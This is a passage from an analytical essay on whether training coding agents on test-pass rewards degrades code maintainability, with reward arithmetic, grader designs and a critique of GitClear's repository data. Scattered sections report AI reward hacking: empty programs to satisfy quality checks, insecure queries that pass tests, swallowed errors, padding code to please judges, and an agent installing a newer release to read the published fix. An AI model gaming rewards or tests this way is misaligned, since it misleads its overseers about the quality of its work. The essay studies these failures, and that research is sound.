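The loan arithmetic shows what the cheap-repair argument needs. If copying saves $s$ hours now and costs $c$ extra hours at each later change, it breaks even after $s/c$ changes. With $s = 2$ and $c = 0.5$, that is 4 changes. Suppose AI makes writing $w$ times cheaper and later changes $m$ times cheaper. The break-even point becomes

$$\frac{s/w}{c/m} = \frac{s}{c}\cdot\frac{m}{w}$$

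If AI makes both kinds of work five times faster, the copy saves 0.4 hours and adds 0.1 hours to each change, so it still breaks even after 4 changes. AI moves the break-even point only if it speeds up one kind of work more than the other.

| Invented case | Saved by copying | Cost per later change | Break-even | Net loss after 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 hours | 0.5 hours | 4 changes | 3 hours |
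| Writing and later changes both 5 times cheaper | 0.4 hours | 0.1 hours | 4 changes | 0.6 hours |
| Writing 5 times cheaper, later changes 2 times | 0.4 hours | 0.25 hours | 1.6 changes | 2.1 hours |
| Writing 5 times cheaper, later changes 10 times | 0.4 hours | 0.05 hours | 8 changes | 0.1 hours |

In every row, each copy loses less time with AI. But copying becomes a better choice than it was only if AI speeds up later changes more than it speeds up writing. If AI speeds up writing more, a careful team should copy less than it used to.

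The total also depends on how much code people write. DX reports that the average pull request grew from 42 to 72 lines and that developers now merge roughly 25% more of them, which together suggest about twice as many changed lines. If the number of copies also doubles, and writing and later changes each take a fifth of the time they used to, the total time lost falls to about 40% of what it was. If writing takes a fifth of the time but later changes take half, the total rises by about 40%.

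Some evidence suggests that writing code has sped up more than maintaining it. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that Coleman Parkes, a research firm, surveyed organisations using coding agents and found that faster code generation had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Undo, which paid for the survey, sells AI tools for finding the causes of bugs and so has an interest in that result. DX also found that the share of engineers' time spent on new features, as opposed to keeping existing systems running, had risen by only about one percentage point. One would expect a larger rise if maintenance now took very little time, but teams may be using the time saved to clear old debt, as Graham would hope. The DX figure also depends on how teams label their work.

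Cleaning up a copy happens once, while leaving it in place adds work to every change. But developers usually copy code to avoid searching for an existing helper, and whoever removes the copy later has to do that search anyway. Removing one copy will therefore seldom take less work than reusing the helper would have. Removing fifty copies of the same function takes less work per copy, because one search covers them all. Instacart's speed-up came from this kind of repetitive work.

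Ordinary test rewards also teach clean-up poorly. Refactoring leaves behaviour unchanged, so a pure refactoring task has no fail-to-pass test, and an empty patch passes every test that a perfect refactoring would. Agents can still be good at refactoring, but they must have learned it from something other than these rewards, such as human code or other kinds of training.

### Reviewers and customers

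Willison's remark about choice implies that the team is responsible. A reviewer who sees `to_date` in a pull request can ask the agent to call the existing helper instead, which keeps the second parser out of the project. This kind of review penalizes poor quality at merge time, whatever reward the model was trained on.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, an economics study that Houck cites, found that very little AI-written code reaches deployment, so some kind of filter clearly exists. But code can be dropped for many reasons, such as a failed test or an abandoned feature, so a high rate of loss does not show that reviewers are catching duplication. Houck also worries that reviewers are more likely to approve larger pull requests without reading them closely. If so, review is getting weaker as agents produce more code.

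DX's failure data suggest that the filter works much better in some companies than in others. The change failure rate, which DX bases on rollbacks and failed releases, rose by about 3 percentage points in the worst companies and fell in others. A 3-point rise from the industry benchmark of 4% would mean 75% more failures. The rate covers failures at release, which are easier to notice than a slow rise in maintenance work.

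Customers could also influence quality by choosing between coding agents. A company that loses users because its agent writes messy code has a reason to change how it trains the agent, and Cursor's reward for succinct code that follows engineering principles would suit such customers. But users first have to connect the mess to the agent, and by the time a second parser causes trouble, several people and more than one agent may have edited the file. The complaints that the Qwen Team counted were mostly about errors and misunderstood requests, which users notice immediately.

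A maintainer who rejects a copied function protects that project, but the rejection doesn't change the model by itself. The agent will be just as likely to copy a function in the next project unless its developer uses the rejection to train it.

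## The view that maintainability can be added to the reward

A company that trains coding agents can reward more than passing tests. It can run a code-analysis tool on each patch, have another model grade it, compare it with the patch the project's developers wrote, or check how well later tasks go when they build on it. Each method gives a score for some part of maintainability, which can be added to the reward.

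### How large a penalty would it take?

In the invented example from the section on unpriced quality, complete selection on passing raised the copied share from 40% to 50%, because copies passed more often than reuse. Real training stops short of complete selection. If it multiplies the probability of a passing attempt relative to a failing one by nine (in the selection formula, $\exp(1/\beta) = 9$), then for every 100 starting attempts, the 30 passing copies have a weight of 270 and the 10 failing copies have a weight of 10. All 100 attempts have a total weight of 580, so copying settles at about 48%.

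Now subtract a penalty $c$ from the reward of every attempt that copies, which multiplies the weight of copying by $9^{-c}$. Reuse keeps its weight of 300, so copying returns to 40% when its own weight falls from 280 to 200:

$$280 \times 9^{-c} = 200, \qquad c = \frac{\ln 1.4}{\ln 9} \approx 0.15$$

A penalty of 15% of the reward for passing would therefore undo the drift. If training selects more strongly, a much smaller penalty is enough. With β = 0.001, the value that Robeyns and Aitchison used, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.0004. At that β, a penalty of 0.15 would eliminate all copying, including copies a sensible engineer would keep, such as separate date rules for customers and for a bank's files.

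The calculation also assumes that the penalty applies to every copy. Suppose half of the copies are pasted text, half are rewrites, and the tool finds only pasted text. The 0.15 penalty then lowers copying from 48% to only about 44%. A penalty of 1 lowers it to 34% because the model reuses code more often, but rewrites, which the tool misses, grow from 24% of all attempts to 31%.

### Scores from code-analysis tools

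Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined tests with code analysis in a method called REAL, which Yao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The reward is

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

where $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of unit tests passed and $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the analysis finds no problems and 0 otherwise. Code that does not run gets −1. For maintainability, the analysis tool is MyPy, which reports missing or inconsistent type annotations in Python (notes on what kind of value a function takes and returns).

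They trained small open models on 2,038 programming puzzles and tested them on 519 others. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, did as follows:

| Training reward | Passes all tests | No MyPy problems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| Tests only | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| MyPy only | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| Tests and MyPy | 67% | 92% | 62% |

Adding MyPy to the reward did not reduce this model's correctness. The table also includes the before-and-after comparison that Robeyns and Aitchison's results lack, which shows that training on tests alone hardly changed the share of programs without MyPy problems.

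The results for security were different. Yao and colleagues checked solutions to 85 database tasks for queries that an attacker could hijack by typing commands into an input field. Training on tests alone cut the share of safe programs from 88% to 6% in the largest model and cut it steeply in the two smaller ones. Code that pastes user input straight into a query passes any test that doesn't include such an attack. This result is about security rather than maintainability, but it is direct evidence that an outcome reward can damage a property it leaves out.

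When early experiments rewarded quality alone, the model learned to submit empty programs or only comments, which contain nothing for an analysis tool to report. The smallest model, trained on MyPy alone, wrote code with no MyPy problems 99.8% of the time, but its code passed the tests 4% of the time.

A weighted sum only partly closes this loophole. If the two terms count equally, an empty program that runs gets 0.5 for having no problems, the same score as a working program that passes its tests but has one missing annotation.

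MyPy also measures only a narrow part of maintainability. The puzzles are self-contained, with solutions averaging 152 tokens, so there is no project to copy from. In the date example, changing the first line of the copied function to `def to_date(text: str) -> date:` would very likely satisfy MyPy without removing the duplication. A programmer can also silence MyPy with a `# type: ignore` comment, or by giving a value the type `Any`, which turns off most checks on it. A reward that counts warnings encourages both tricks unless the developers set MyPy to reject them.

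Robeyns and Aitchison used a broader score. Their library runs several tools that check complexity, unused code, style, security and speed, and weights each finding from 0.5 (information) to 10 (critical). If $W$ is the weighted total, the quality score is $1/(1+W)$. The full reward adds 0.2 for a well-formed answer, 0.3 times the share of tests passed, and 0.5 times the quality score.

| Model | Quality, without → with the quality term | Correctness, without → with |
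|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.77 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.22 |

The weights may help explain why OLMo got worse at passing tests. One medium-severity finding, with a weight of 2.5, lowers the quality score to 0.29. A fully correct program with that one finding gets a reward of 0.64, while a program that fails every test but has no findings gets 0.70.

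The score would also barely change when a patch adds a problem to a large project. If the existing code already has $W = 100$, one more medium finding lowers the reward by about 0.0001. To train agents on real repositories, a developer would have to count only the findings that a patch adds.

To check for reward gaming, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of Qwen's solutions without saying which model wrote which, and asked which was higher quality. The raters chose the solution from quality-reward training in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This is good evidence that the score reflects something people notice, such as type hints or the absence of an unused import, but it doesn't show that the code is easier to change. A later section examines how reliable such ratings are.

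Kadam compared techniques for improving code quality with the simple method of generating several answers and keeping the one that a ranking formula scores best. With the same number of model calls, fine-tuning for quality and repeatedly fixing analysis warnings clearly beat that method only on the warnings their own tools counted. A model acting as judge rated the repeatedly fixed code lower for every model tested. Kadam's review also found fixes that satisfied an analysis tool but not human reviewers.

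Splitting functions, the trick mentioned earlier for lowering complexity scores, can improve the code. Suppose a function that scores 12 is split into two that score about 6 and 7. The code improves if the split follows a natural boundary, but if it falls at an arbitrary line, the reader has to follow the same branches across two functions.

### Graders that read the project

Neither of these two teams lists repeating a function that the project already has as a maintainability problem. A grader can notice that `to_date` repeats `parse_date` only if it can look at the rest of the code.

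A learned grader's scores depend on its training labels. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read an agent's whole attempt and answer yes or no, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The labels came from fail-to-pass tests, so this grader would not separate the reuse patch from the copy patch, and neither would the one in *SWE-Critix*. Using the *SWE-RM* grader in reinforcement learning raised the solve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3 percentage points over training with tests alone.

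Their experiments also show that it is hard to tell a good grader from a bad one before training. Two early graders were almost equally useful for picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training was steady with one and collapsed with the other. The better grader separated passing from failing attempts across the whole range, and its scores matched the real odds of success more closely. Matching the odds took a lot of data, and the error was seven times as large for a grader trained on 500 examples as for one trained on 100,000. Tests can label 100,000 attempts automatically, but nobody can label an attempt for maintainability until somebody changes the code.

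A written checklist, or *rubric*, needs fewer labels. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) have an expert agent explore the repository and write a checklist for scoring patches. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar agent that sees the task, the old code and only the line count of the developers' fix. Its criteria name the functions it found, so a rubric for the date task could include "converts the start date with `parse_date`".

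Many rubrics used in training mostly grade things other than maintainability. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source training framework, gives a weight of 0.15 to the quality of the final patch and 0.85 to how well the agent tested its own work. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model-based judge that scores fault diagnosis, checking after the fix, and execution strategy.

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, went further with its MiMo-V2.6 models. As Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, explain, a grader model looks at all 16 attempts at a task together, can run its own checks, and scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Here are the real weights with invented scores for the date patches:

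| Criterion | Weight | Reuse patch | Copy patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 0.30 | 5 | 5 |
| Precise implementation | 0.25 | 5 | 4 |
| Minimal changes | 0.20 | 5 | 3 |
| No unintended side effects | 0.15 | 5 | 5 |
| Consistent with the codebase | 0.10 | 5 | 2 |
| **Weighted score** | | **5.00** | **4.05** |

The minimal changes criterion penalises redundant helper functions, and the consistency criterion favours reuse of existing code. The top tier requires at least 4 on every criterion, so the copy patch falls in the middle tier. If it is the only patch in that tier, its credit is multiplied by 0.85.

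Suppose a group contains these two patches and two failures. Each attempt's credit starts as its reward minus the group average, so the passing patches get +0.5 each and the failures −0.5 each. The discount cuts the copy patch's credit to 0.425. Xiaomi then scales up the credit of both passing patches so that it totals 1 again, which gives 0.54 to the reuse patch and 0.46 to the copy patch. Training still reinforces copying, but slightly less than reuse.

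When Dong and colleagues left out the scaling, failures outweighed successes, and the average length of a training attempt grew from 47,000 to 114,000 tokens in 30 steps, compared with 70,000 when they included it.

In a comparison on the smaller MiMo model, the pass rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, fell from 58.5% to 50.2% between steps 20 and 28 of test-only training, and the team stopped the run. The run with the quality grader did better, reaching 62.2% by then, perhaps because the test-only agents' attempts grew so long that more of them hit the length limit.

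There is less evidence on quality itself. Claude Opus 5 scored anonymised attempts at 30 of the tasks on the same five criteria, and the average was 4.03 with the grader and 3.70 without. In this comparison, no people rated the code or built on it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on the models, adds that separate audits of test-only training found more and more workarounds that made code harder to maintain, such as swallowed errors, loosened validation and branches for compatibility problems that might never arise. This is the most direct support so far for the claim that test rewards worsen maintainability, but the report gives no counts and comes from the company that built the grader.

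For tasks that most attempts pass, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by a score for the solution and a score for the agent's working method. A failed attempt still gets 0, so the model has no incentive to submit an empty program. The two scores also let the model learn from a group in which every attempt passes.

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in such groups, which Cursor avoids by skipping that step. Suppose four attempts all pass and one loses 0.02 for style. Dividing by the standard deviation would give that attempt a score of −1.73, which is lower than the −1 for failing the tests in the earlier example with two passes and two failures.

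Models can also learn to please graders. *The Verification Horizon* reports that when a judge model scored web pages from their source code and screenshots, models in training wrote longer and longer styling and script code to raise their scores. The Qwen Team fixed this with a judge that uses the page in a browser and scores how it behaves. This kind of fix doesn't work for maintainability, because a page with two date parsers behaves the same as a page with one.

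Scale's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that judges preferred the trained model when they had a rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they did not. The gains were mostly in criteria that check whether something is present, while conciseness and overall quality fell. The study is not specific to code, but a rubric item such as "documents the new function" would likewise encourage a model to add documentation even if the code became worse overall.

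Careful rubrics take a lot of work. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark for which open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. The process included adversarial testing because rubric grading is subjective. At that rate, a training set the size of REAL's 2,038 puzzles would take about 40 working years.

### Similarity to the developers' own patch

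A merged patch has been through a project's review, so a new patch's similarity to it might be an easily computed proxy for quality. SWE-RL uses this similarity as its reward instead of test results. It doesn't have to install and run each project, so it can train on far more public code history.

The date example shows what such a score does. Python's standard text-comparison tool computes similarity as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both texts. Suppose the developers' fix was `start = parse_date(start_text)`, and compare only the new lines:

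| Patch | Works? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `start = parse_date(start_text)` | Yes | 1.00 |
| `start = parse_date(end_text)` | No, it uses the wrong date | 0.86 |
| Copies the parser as `to_date`, then calls it | Yes | 0.30 |

The score separates reuse from copying very clearly, but it also ranks a broken patch far above a working one. Masud and colleagues recommend similarity only as an aid to test results. Even used that way, the score would be lower for a good solution that differs from the developers' own, and it would reward pasting a helper if the developers had done the same.

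Rewarding similarity to the developers' patch also strengthens the incentive to look up the published fix, since an exact copy earns a perfect score. *MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent that was asked to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, and instead installed a newer release to read the fix. Dong and colleagues let their grader consult the developers' patch to understand a task, but do not count resemblance to it as quality.

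### Success on later tasks

The most faithful signal would be whether the next person or agent can change the code, a test that the copy patch in the first section was not put to. Training could give a second agent a follow-on task in the code left by each finished patch, and count part of its result toward the first agent's reward.

The difficulty is noise. Suppose a flaw lowers the success rate on follow-on tasks from 50% by 5.6 percentage points, a figure from the evidence on agent-written code in a later section. The usual rule of thumb for the number of runs needed in each of two groups is

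$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.25}{0.056^2} \approx 1{,}300$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from asking for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Comparing the reuse patch with the copy patch would therefore take about 2,600 follow-on runs. Xiaomi's large training runs use 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each per update, or about 25,000 attempts. Judging every attempt this precisely would take more than 30 million runs per update.

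One follow-on run per attempt would still push the model in the right direction, though only weakly, because noise averages out over many tasks. Copying would lose an average of 0.056 of a reward of 1, which lowers its share in the selection formula from 48% to about 45%. To bring the share back to 40%, follow-on success would have to count nearly three times as much as the original task, which would also nearly triple the noise.

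The choice of follow-on task makes a bigger difference. If only one task in ten touches the copied logic, the average fall shrinks to 0.56 points and the number of runs needed per group rises a hundredfold, to about 130,000. A designer could pick tasks that are sure to touch the changed code, such as the request for slashes in dates, and run both patches on the same tasks to remove some of the noise. But then the designer has to guess which changes are coming, and an agent could learn to add options that are useful only for those changes. It could also leave hints for the next agent in comments, which would raise follow-on success without improving the code.

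### What companies disclose

Little is public about the rewards behind commercial coding agents. Xiaomi gives the most detail, including the weights and discount factors above. It also reports that an early version of its grader, which used Claude Opus 5, took about 2,000 seconds per group of attempts. By its account, a model trained for grading cut this to about 600 seconds. Those times help explain why a company might prefer to stay with tests, even though Xiaomi reduces the delay by grading finished groups while other attempts are still running.

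Cursor does not say how heavily it weights its rewards for succinctness, engineering principles and coding style, or what does the scoring. It describes watching for new habits during training and adding rewards to correct them. At one point, the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, a habit that tests would never penalise.

Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) comes closest to directly penalizing patches that copy code. Cosine, which makes coding agents, lowers the reward of a successful attempt for needless complexity, dead code, departures from the project's conventions, and new logic where an existing utility would do. It reports that its model scored about 28% higher on a test called Slop-Bench than the model it started from, a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. It does not publish weights or say whether correctness suffered.

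Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) focused mainly on the coding model's speed and benchmark scores. A fuller version on the site of WWT, a technology services company, says Cognition also taught the model to write clean, maintainable code, with less verbose output and fewer unnecessary error handlers. That version credits high-quality examples from senior engineers and open-source maintainers, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from the reward.

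## Repository trends: the GitClear reports and the dispute over them

The most widely quoted evidence that real repositories are getting worse comes from GitClear, the analytics company whose definitions of copying and churn appeared in the first section. Its four main reports cover code changes made between 2020 and 2026. In every report that compares years, copying rises and moved lines fall. The dispute is about how much these measures changed and whether AI is the cause.

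### How GitClear sorts changed lines

Most tools count a changed line as either added or deleted, but GitClear uses seven categories. Harding and Kloster drop the category for trivial changes, such as spacing, and report each of the other six as a share of the total.

| Category | Rule | Example in the date program |
|---|---|---|
| Added | A new line that is not a small edit of an old one | Writing `to_date` in the report file |
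| Deleted | A line that someone removes and does not restore for two weeks | Removing `to_date` a month later |
| Updated | An edit of about three words or fewer to an existing line | Changing `start = start_text` to `start = parse_date(start_text)` |
| Moved | A line cut and pasted unchanged into another file or function | Taking `parse_date` out of the invoice file and putting it in `dates.py` |
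| Copied | The same line committed to several files or functions at once | Pasting a new parser into three report files in one commit |
| Find/replaced | The same string swapped in three or more places | Renaming `parse_date` throughout the project |

Churn is measured separately from these six categories, using the two-week rule from the first section, so an added or updated line can also count as churned.

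GitClear's rule for counting copied lines is less certain than the table suggests. A draft of the first report by Harding and Kloster defines copied lines as those repeated within a day, while the published version defines them as those repeated within one commit. Both versions give the same yearly totals, so at least one definition does not match what GitClear counted.

Because the six shares add up to 100%, one of them can fall even when the activity it measures hardly changes. Moved lines fell from 25.0% of changes in 2020 to 16.9% in 2023. But moved lines per person committing code fell only 8%, from about 453 a year to about 417, while total changed lines per person rose 36%. So developers were still reorganising code nearly as much as before, but they were adding a lot more code.

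### From 2020 to 2024

The January 2024 report covers 153 million changed lines. About two-thirds came from companies that had agreed to share anonymised data, and the rest came from open-source projects, mostly run by Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Harding and Kloster also projected each share for 2024, and these projections can be checked against later figures.

| Share of changed lines | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, projected | 2024, later figure |
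|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 39.2% | 39.5% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 43.6% | 46% |
| Moved | 25.0% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 16.9% | 13.4% | under 10% |
| Copied | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Churned | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% | 5.7% |

The later figures mostly come from GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), which extends the data to 211 million lines and the end of 2024. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, reports in *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) that the sample combined private repositories with 25 of the largest open-source projects, and that 2024 was the first year in which copied lines outnumbered moved ones. The figure for moved lines comes from a blog post, *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact on code*, and the figure for copied lines comes from the blogger Maric. The 5.7% churn figure comes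 from a page by the software vendor Larridin, which is not a careful source, as its 2025 figure will show.

Harding's slides from October 2025, LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI*, put churn at 5.1% in 2025, well below the 7.1% projected a year earlier. The figures in the other three rows changed more than projected.

None of the projections deserved much trust, because of how they were made. Harding and Kloster had an OpenAI model fit a quadratic curve to the figures for 2022 and 2023. Infinitely many quadratic curves pass through two points, and the model's answers just repeat the change from 2022 to 2023. For churn, that gives 5.53 + (5.53 − 3.97) = 7.09. The model's output, printed in the appendix, includes a warning that a fit to two points could be badly wrong.

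Some of GitClear's figures for past years also changed between reports. The October 2025 slides give churn in 2022 as 3.3%, while the first report gave 4.0%. In the first report's data, the share of revised lines that were more than a month old fell from about 25% in 2020 to 19% in 2023, but the blog post on the 2025 report gives 30% for 2020 and 20% for 2024. Either the decline stopped in 2024 or GitClear changed its sample or method. Either way, it is risky to join figures from different reports into one series.

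### Developers who use AI and developers who don't

For the third report, GitClear collected usage data directly from the providers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) compared 2,172 developer-weeks at commercial companies between September and December 2025, grouped by how much AI each developer used.

Regular users produced far more output than non-users but also far more problems, so Harding divided the figure for each problem by output. Regular users' output was 4.2 times that of non-users, averaged across four measures: commits, pull requests opened, test code, and *Diff Delta*, GitClear's own score for lasting, substantive change.

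| Per week | Non-users | Regular users | Multiple | Multiple ÷ 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 9.4 | 2.24 |
| Copied lines | not given | not given | 4.1 | 0.98 |
| Teammates' review time | 133 minutes | 416 minutes | 3.1 | 0.74 |

(The 9 is rounded, so 87 ÷ 9 does not give exactly 9.4.)

Regular AI users therefore copied about as much per unit of output as people who did not use AI, but their churn per unit of output was 2.2 times as high. Elsewhere in the report, Harding gives the output multiple as 4.7, which is the average for commits and Diff Delta alone. With that figure, the ratio for copying drops to 0.87 and the ratio for churn to 2.0, so the conclusion holds.

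The extra churn has several possible explanations besides bad code. Harding, citing older research on changing requirements, notes that churn also comes from causes such as an indecisive product plan. Commit habits probably matter too, because rewrites of a function count as churn only if the developer pushed the earlier versions. Regular AI users made 22.5 commits a week, compared with 4.3 for non-users, so more of their drafts were recorded.

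Churn also didn't rise steadily with AI use. For every 100 points of Diff Delta, non-users churned about 4.1 lines, regular users 9.3, and the heaviest users 5.6. Harding cautions that the heaviest group is small, but one would expect it to have the most churn if AI-written code needed constant rewriting.

Harding's main conclusion is that most of the gap in output comes from who uses AI. Heavy users are more often senior engineers, more often work at startups, and may turn to AI in weeks when they are already productive. In GitClear's data, the median startup developer produces 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large company. Harding found that regular users' output had risen 25% from the same weeks a year earlier, far less than the 320% gap between them and non-users.

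The "~25%" in the report's summary compares developers with their past selves, while the "9x higher code churn" next to it compares them with other people. Because the two figures appear together, readers could easily mistake them for the gain and the harm from adopting AI. A churn figure comparable to the 25% would be the change in the same developers' churn over that year, which the text of the report does not give.

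Harding also attributes the modest copying figure to experienced developers, who know the problems duplication causes and remove it before it reaches the project. If so, copying should increase as less experienced people take up the tools, and Harding predicted that by the end of 2026 it would be highest among middling users of AI.

### The 2026 figures

The latest report covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, and about a quarter of all commits in it were AI-assisted. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives these results:

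| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplication (five or more repeated lines in a row) | up 81% |
| Error masking | up 47% |
| Calls to other functions in new commits | down 35% |
| Moved lines | down 70% |
| Changes to code untouched for more than a year | down 74% |

Error masking is new to GitClear's reports. It counts code that suppresses signs of trouble, such as blocks that catch an error and carry on, or methods that do nothing. In the date program, it would look like this:

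```python
try:
    start = parse_date(start_text)
except ValueError:
    start = None
```

The monthly report no longer crashes on a badly typed date, so a test that only checks for a crash would pass. But the user may get a report for the wrong period without being told. Harding's explanation is that working out which inputs a function will really receive takes time and tokens, while code that never throws an error is quick to write. This GitClear measure matches the evidence on rewards most closely, since Xiaomi's audits also found more swallowed errors as test-only training went on. However, it counts sensible error-catching blocks along with careless ones, and a program that reads customers' files should catch some errors.

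Some of the trends may be slowing. Harding told LeadDev it was encouraging that duplication had not increased as much and that churn had risen "only somewhat", but was more worried about how many measures had changed, especially the neglect of old code.

### How much of this could be AI?

Before 2026, GitClear did not observe which developers used AI. For the first report, Harding and Kloster assumed that no developers used it in 2021, 5–10% did in 2022 and 30% did in 2023. These guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with churn, but with only four yearly points, almost anything that grew late in the period would correlate nearly as strongly. For example, the number of repositories in GitClear's sample, which rose from 497 to 1,294, had a correlation of 0.94.

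The timing of the fall in moved lines also fits poorly with AI as the cause. Their share fell by 4.2 points in 2022, when by GitClear's guess at most a tenth of developers used AI, and by 3.5 points in 2023, when three times as many did.

In the October 2025 slides, moved lines fell from 20.6% of changes in 2022 to 6.9% in 2025. We can estimate a rough upper bound on the direct effect of AI-written code by assuming that it included no moved lines and that everyone else worked exactly as before. If AI wrote a quarter of the changed lines in 2025, the share of moved lines would have fallen to 0.75 × 20.6 = 15.5%. For the share to fall to 6.9%, AI would have had to write about two-thirds of all changed lines.

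The rise in copying, from 9.6% to 16.9% in the same slides, is easier to explain this way. If AI wrote a quarter of the lines and people kept copying at the old rate, about 39% of the AI-written lines would have to be copies, which is high but not absurd.

Nobody knows what share of lines AI writes. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 important open-source repositories and found that the share of commits declaring AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Many developers don't declare it, so the true figures are higher. AI-assisted commits may also be larger than average, which would make AI's share of lines higher than its share of commits. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) estimates that AI generated 1.9% of the code that companies have in production, which includes years of older code.

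AI could also change how people work on code they write themselves. A developer who can get a new function in seconds has less reason to reorganise an old one. Harding and Kloster think something like this is happening, and write that there is "little room to doubt" that the assistants of the time discouraged reuse. But their data leave considerable room for doubt. According to the blog post on the 2025 report, technology companies laid off many people in the same years. A team that has lost its senior engineers may also stop tidying up its code.

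The sample changed as well. Suppose the repositories already in it in 2020 supplied half of the lines in 2023 and still churned 3.3% of them. The repositories added since then would only need to churn about 7.7% of their lines to raise the average to the reported 5.5%. That seems possible if many of them belonged to young companies trying out products, and Harding's figures on startups show how much churn varies with the kind of company. Following the same repositories throughout would remove this problem, but the 2024 report pools whatever repositories were active each year.

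GitClear concedes part of this. Harding wrote in 2026 that all of the company's earlier data showed only "long-term correlations", and presented the new usage data as the remedy. Measuring AI use directly shows who used it, but not what those developers would have done without it. The matched-control comparisons in the next section are better suited to that question.

### A company that sells the measuring tool

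GitClear sells software that tracks churn and duplication, and the first report ends by recommending such tools, including GitClear's own. The company says no other company sorts changes this finely. Harding and Kloster published their database queries and yearly totals, which the per-person figures above use, so anyone can recompute the percentages. But outsiders cannot check whether the software sorted each line correctly.

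Harding replies that the company's main interest is in continued measurement, whatever the results, and that its earlier findings leaned towards the sceptics while the 2026 report found large benefits. This mixed record counts in GitClear's favour, but it does little to answer the commercial worry, because a manager who hears that AI brings both great gains and great risks has good reason to buy a tool that measures them. The bias is more likely to affect what GitClear puts in its headlines, which are what most people repeat, than how it counts lines.

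### One projection and many duplication figures

The most quoted churn figure, 7.1%, is the projection that proved wrong. DevClass, a news site for developers, wrote in its report on the first study that churn was "now at 7.1 percent". Larridin presents the number as a measurement for 2025, attributes it to the 211 million lines in the second report, and concludes that churn "has more than doubled in two years". According to GitClear's own slides, churn rose by about half between 2022 and 2025.

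Duplication is more confusing because GitClear has measured it in several ways. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* adds another version, and so does *Your Developers Feel More Productive. Your Codebase Disagrees* (2026), a webinar advertisement from GitKraken, GitClear's partner on the January 2026 report.

| Figure | What it counts | Comparison | Given by |
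|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% to 12.3% | Copied lines, as a share of changed lines | 2021 and 2024 | Maric |
| 9.6% to 16.9% | Copied lines, as a share of changed lines | 2022 and 2025 | LeadDev, October 2025 slides |
| 8% to 18% | Copied lines, as a share of changed lines | 2021 and 2025 | GitClear, list of research |
| 4 times | "Code cloning" | Headline of the 2025 report | GitClear |
| 8 times | Blocks of five or more lines that repeat nearby code | During 2024 | LeadDev, February 2025 |
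| 10 times | Blocks of five or more lines that repeat nearby code | 2022 and 2024 | LeadDev, February 2025 |
| 10 times | "Code duplication" | "Since 2022", in April 2026 | GitKraken |
| 4.1 times | Copied lines per developer per week | Regular AI users and non-users, late 2025 | Harding |
| 81% more | Runs of five or more repeated lines | 2026 and the years before AI | LeadDev, July 2026 |

The number of copied lines can rise by half while the number of copied blocks rises tenfold. Suppose 100 of a project's 1,000 changed lines are copies, with 5 in one block and 95 scattered. Two years later, 150 of 1,000 are copies, with 50 in ten blocks of 5 and 100 scattered. Both figures would be accurate, and a longer block is probably a better sign than scattered lines that somebody duplicated a whole piece of logic. But someone who hears that duplication is up tenfold will probably imagine ten times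 as much duplicated code.

The eightfold and 81% figures are harder to reconcile, because both are for runs of at least five lines. If such blocks became eight times as common during 2024 but in 2026 were only 1.81 times as common as before AI, more than three-quarters of the increase would have had to disappear. Yet Harding says duplication is still rising, only more slowly. The two reports must therefore count different things under nearly the same description, and the 81% is suspiciously close to the 76% rise in copied lines in the October 2025 slides.

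### What the DORA surveys add

DORA is a Google research programme that surveys software professionals every year about how their teams work and how reliably they release software. It has no stake in GitClear's categories. In their first report, Harding and Kloster named it as a test and expected its 2024 survey to show more failed releases.

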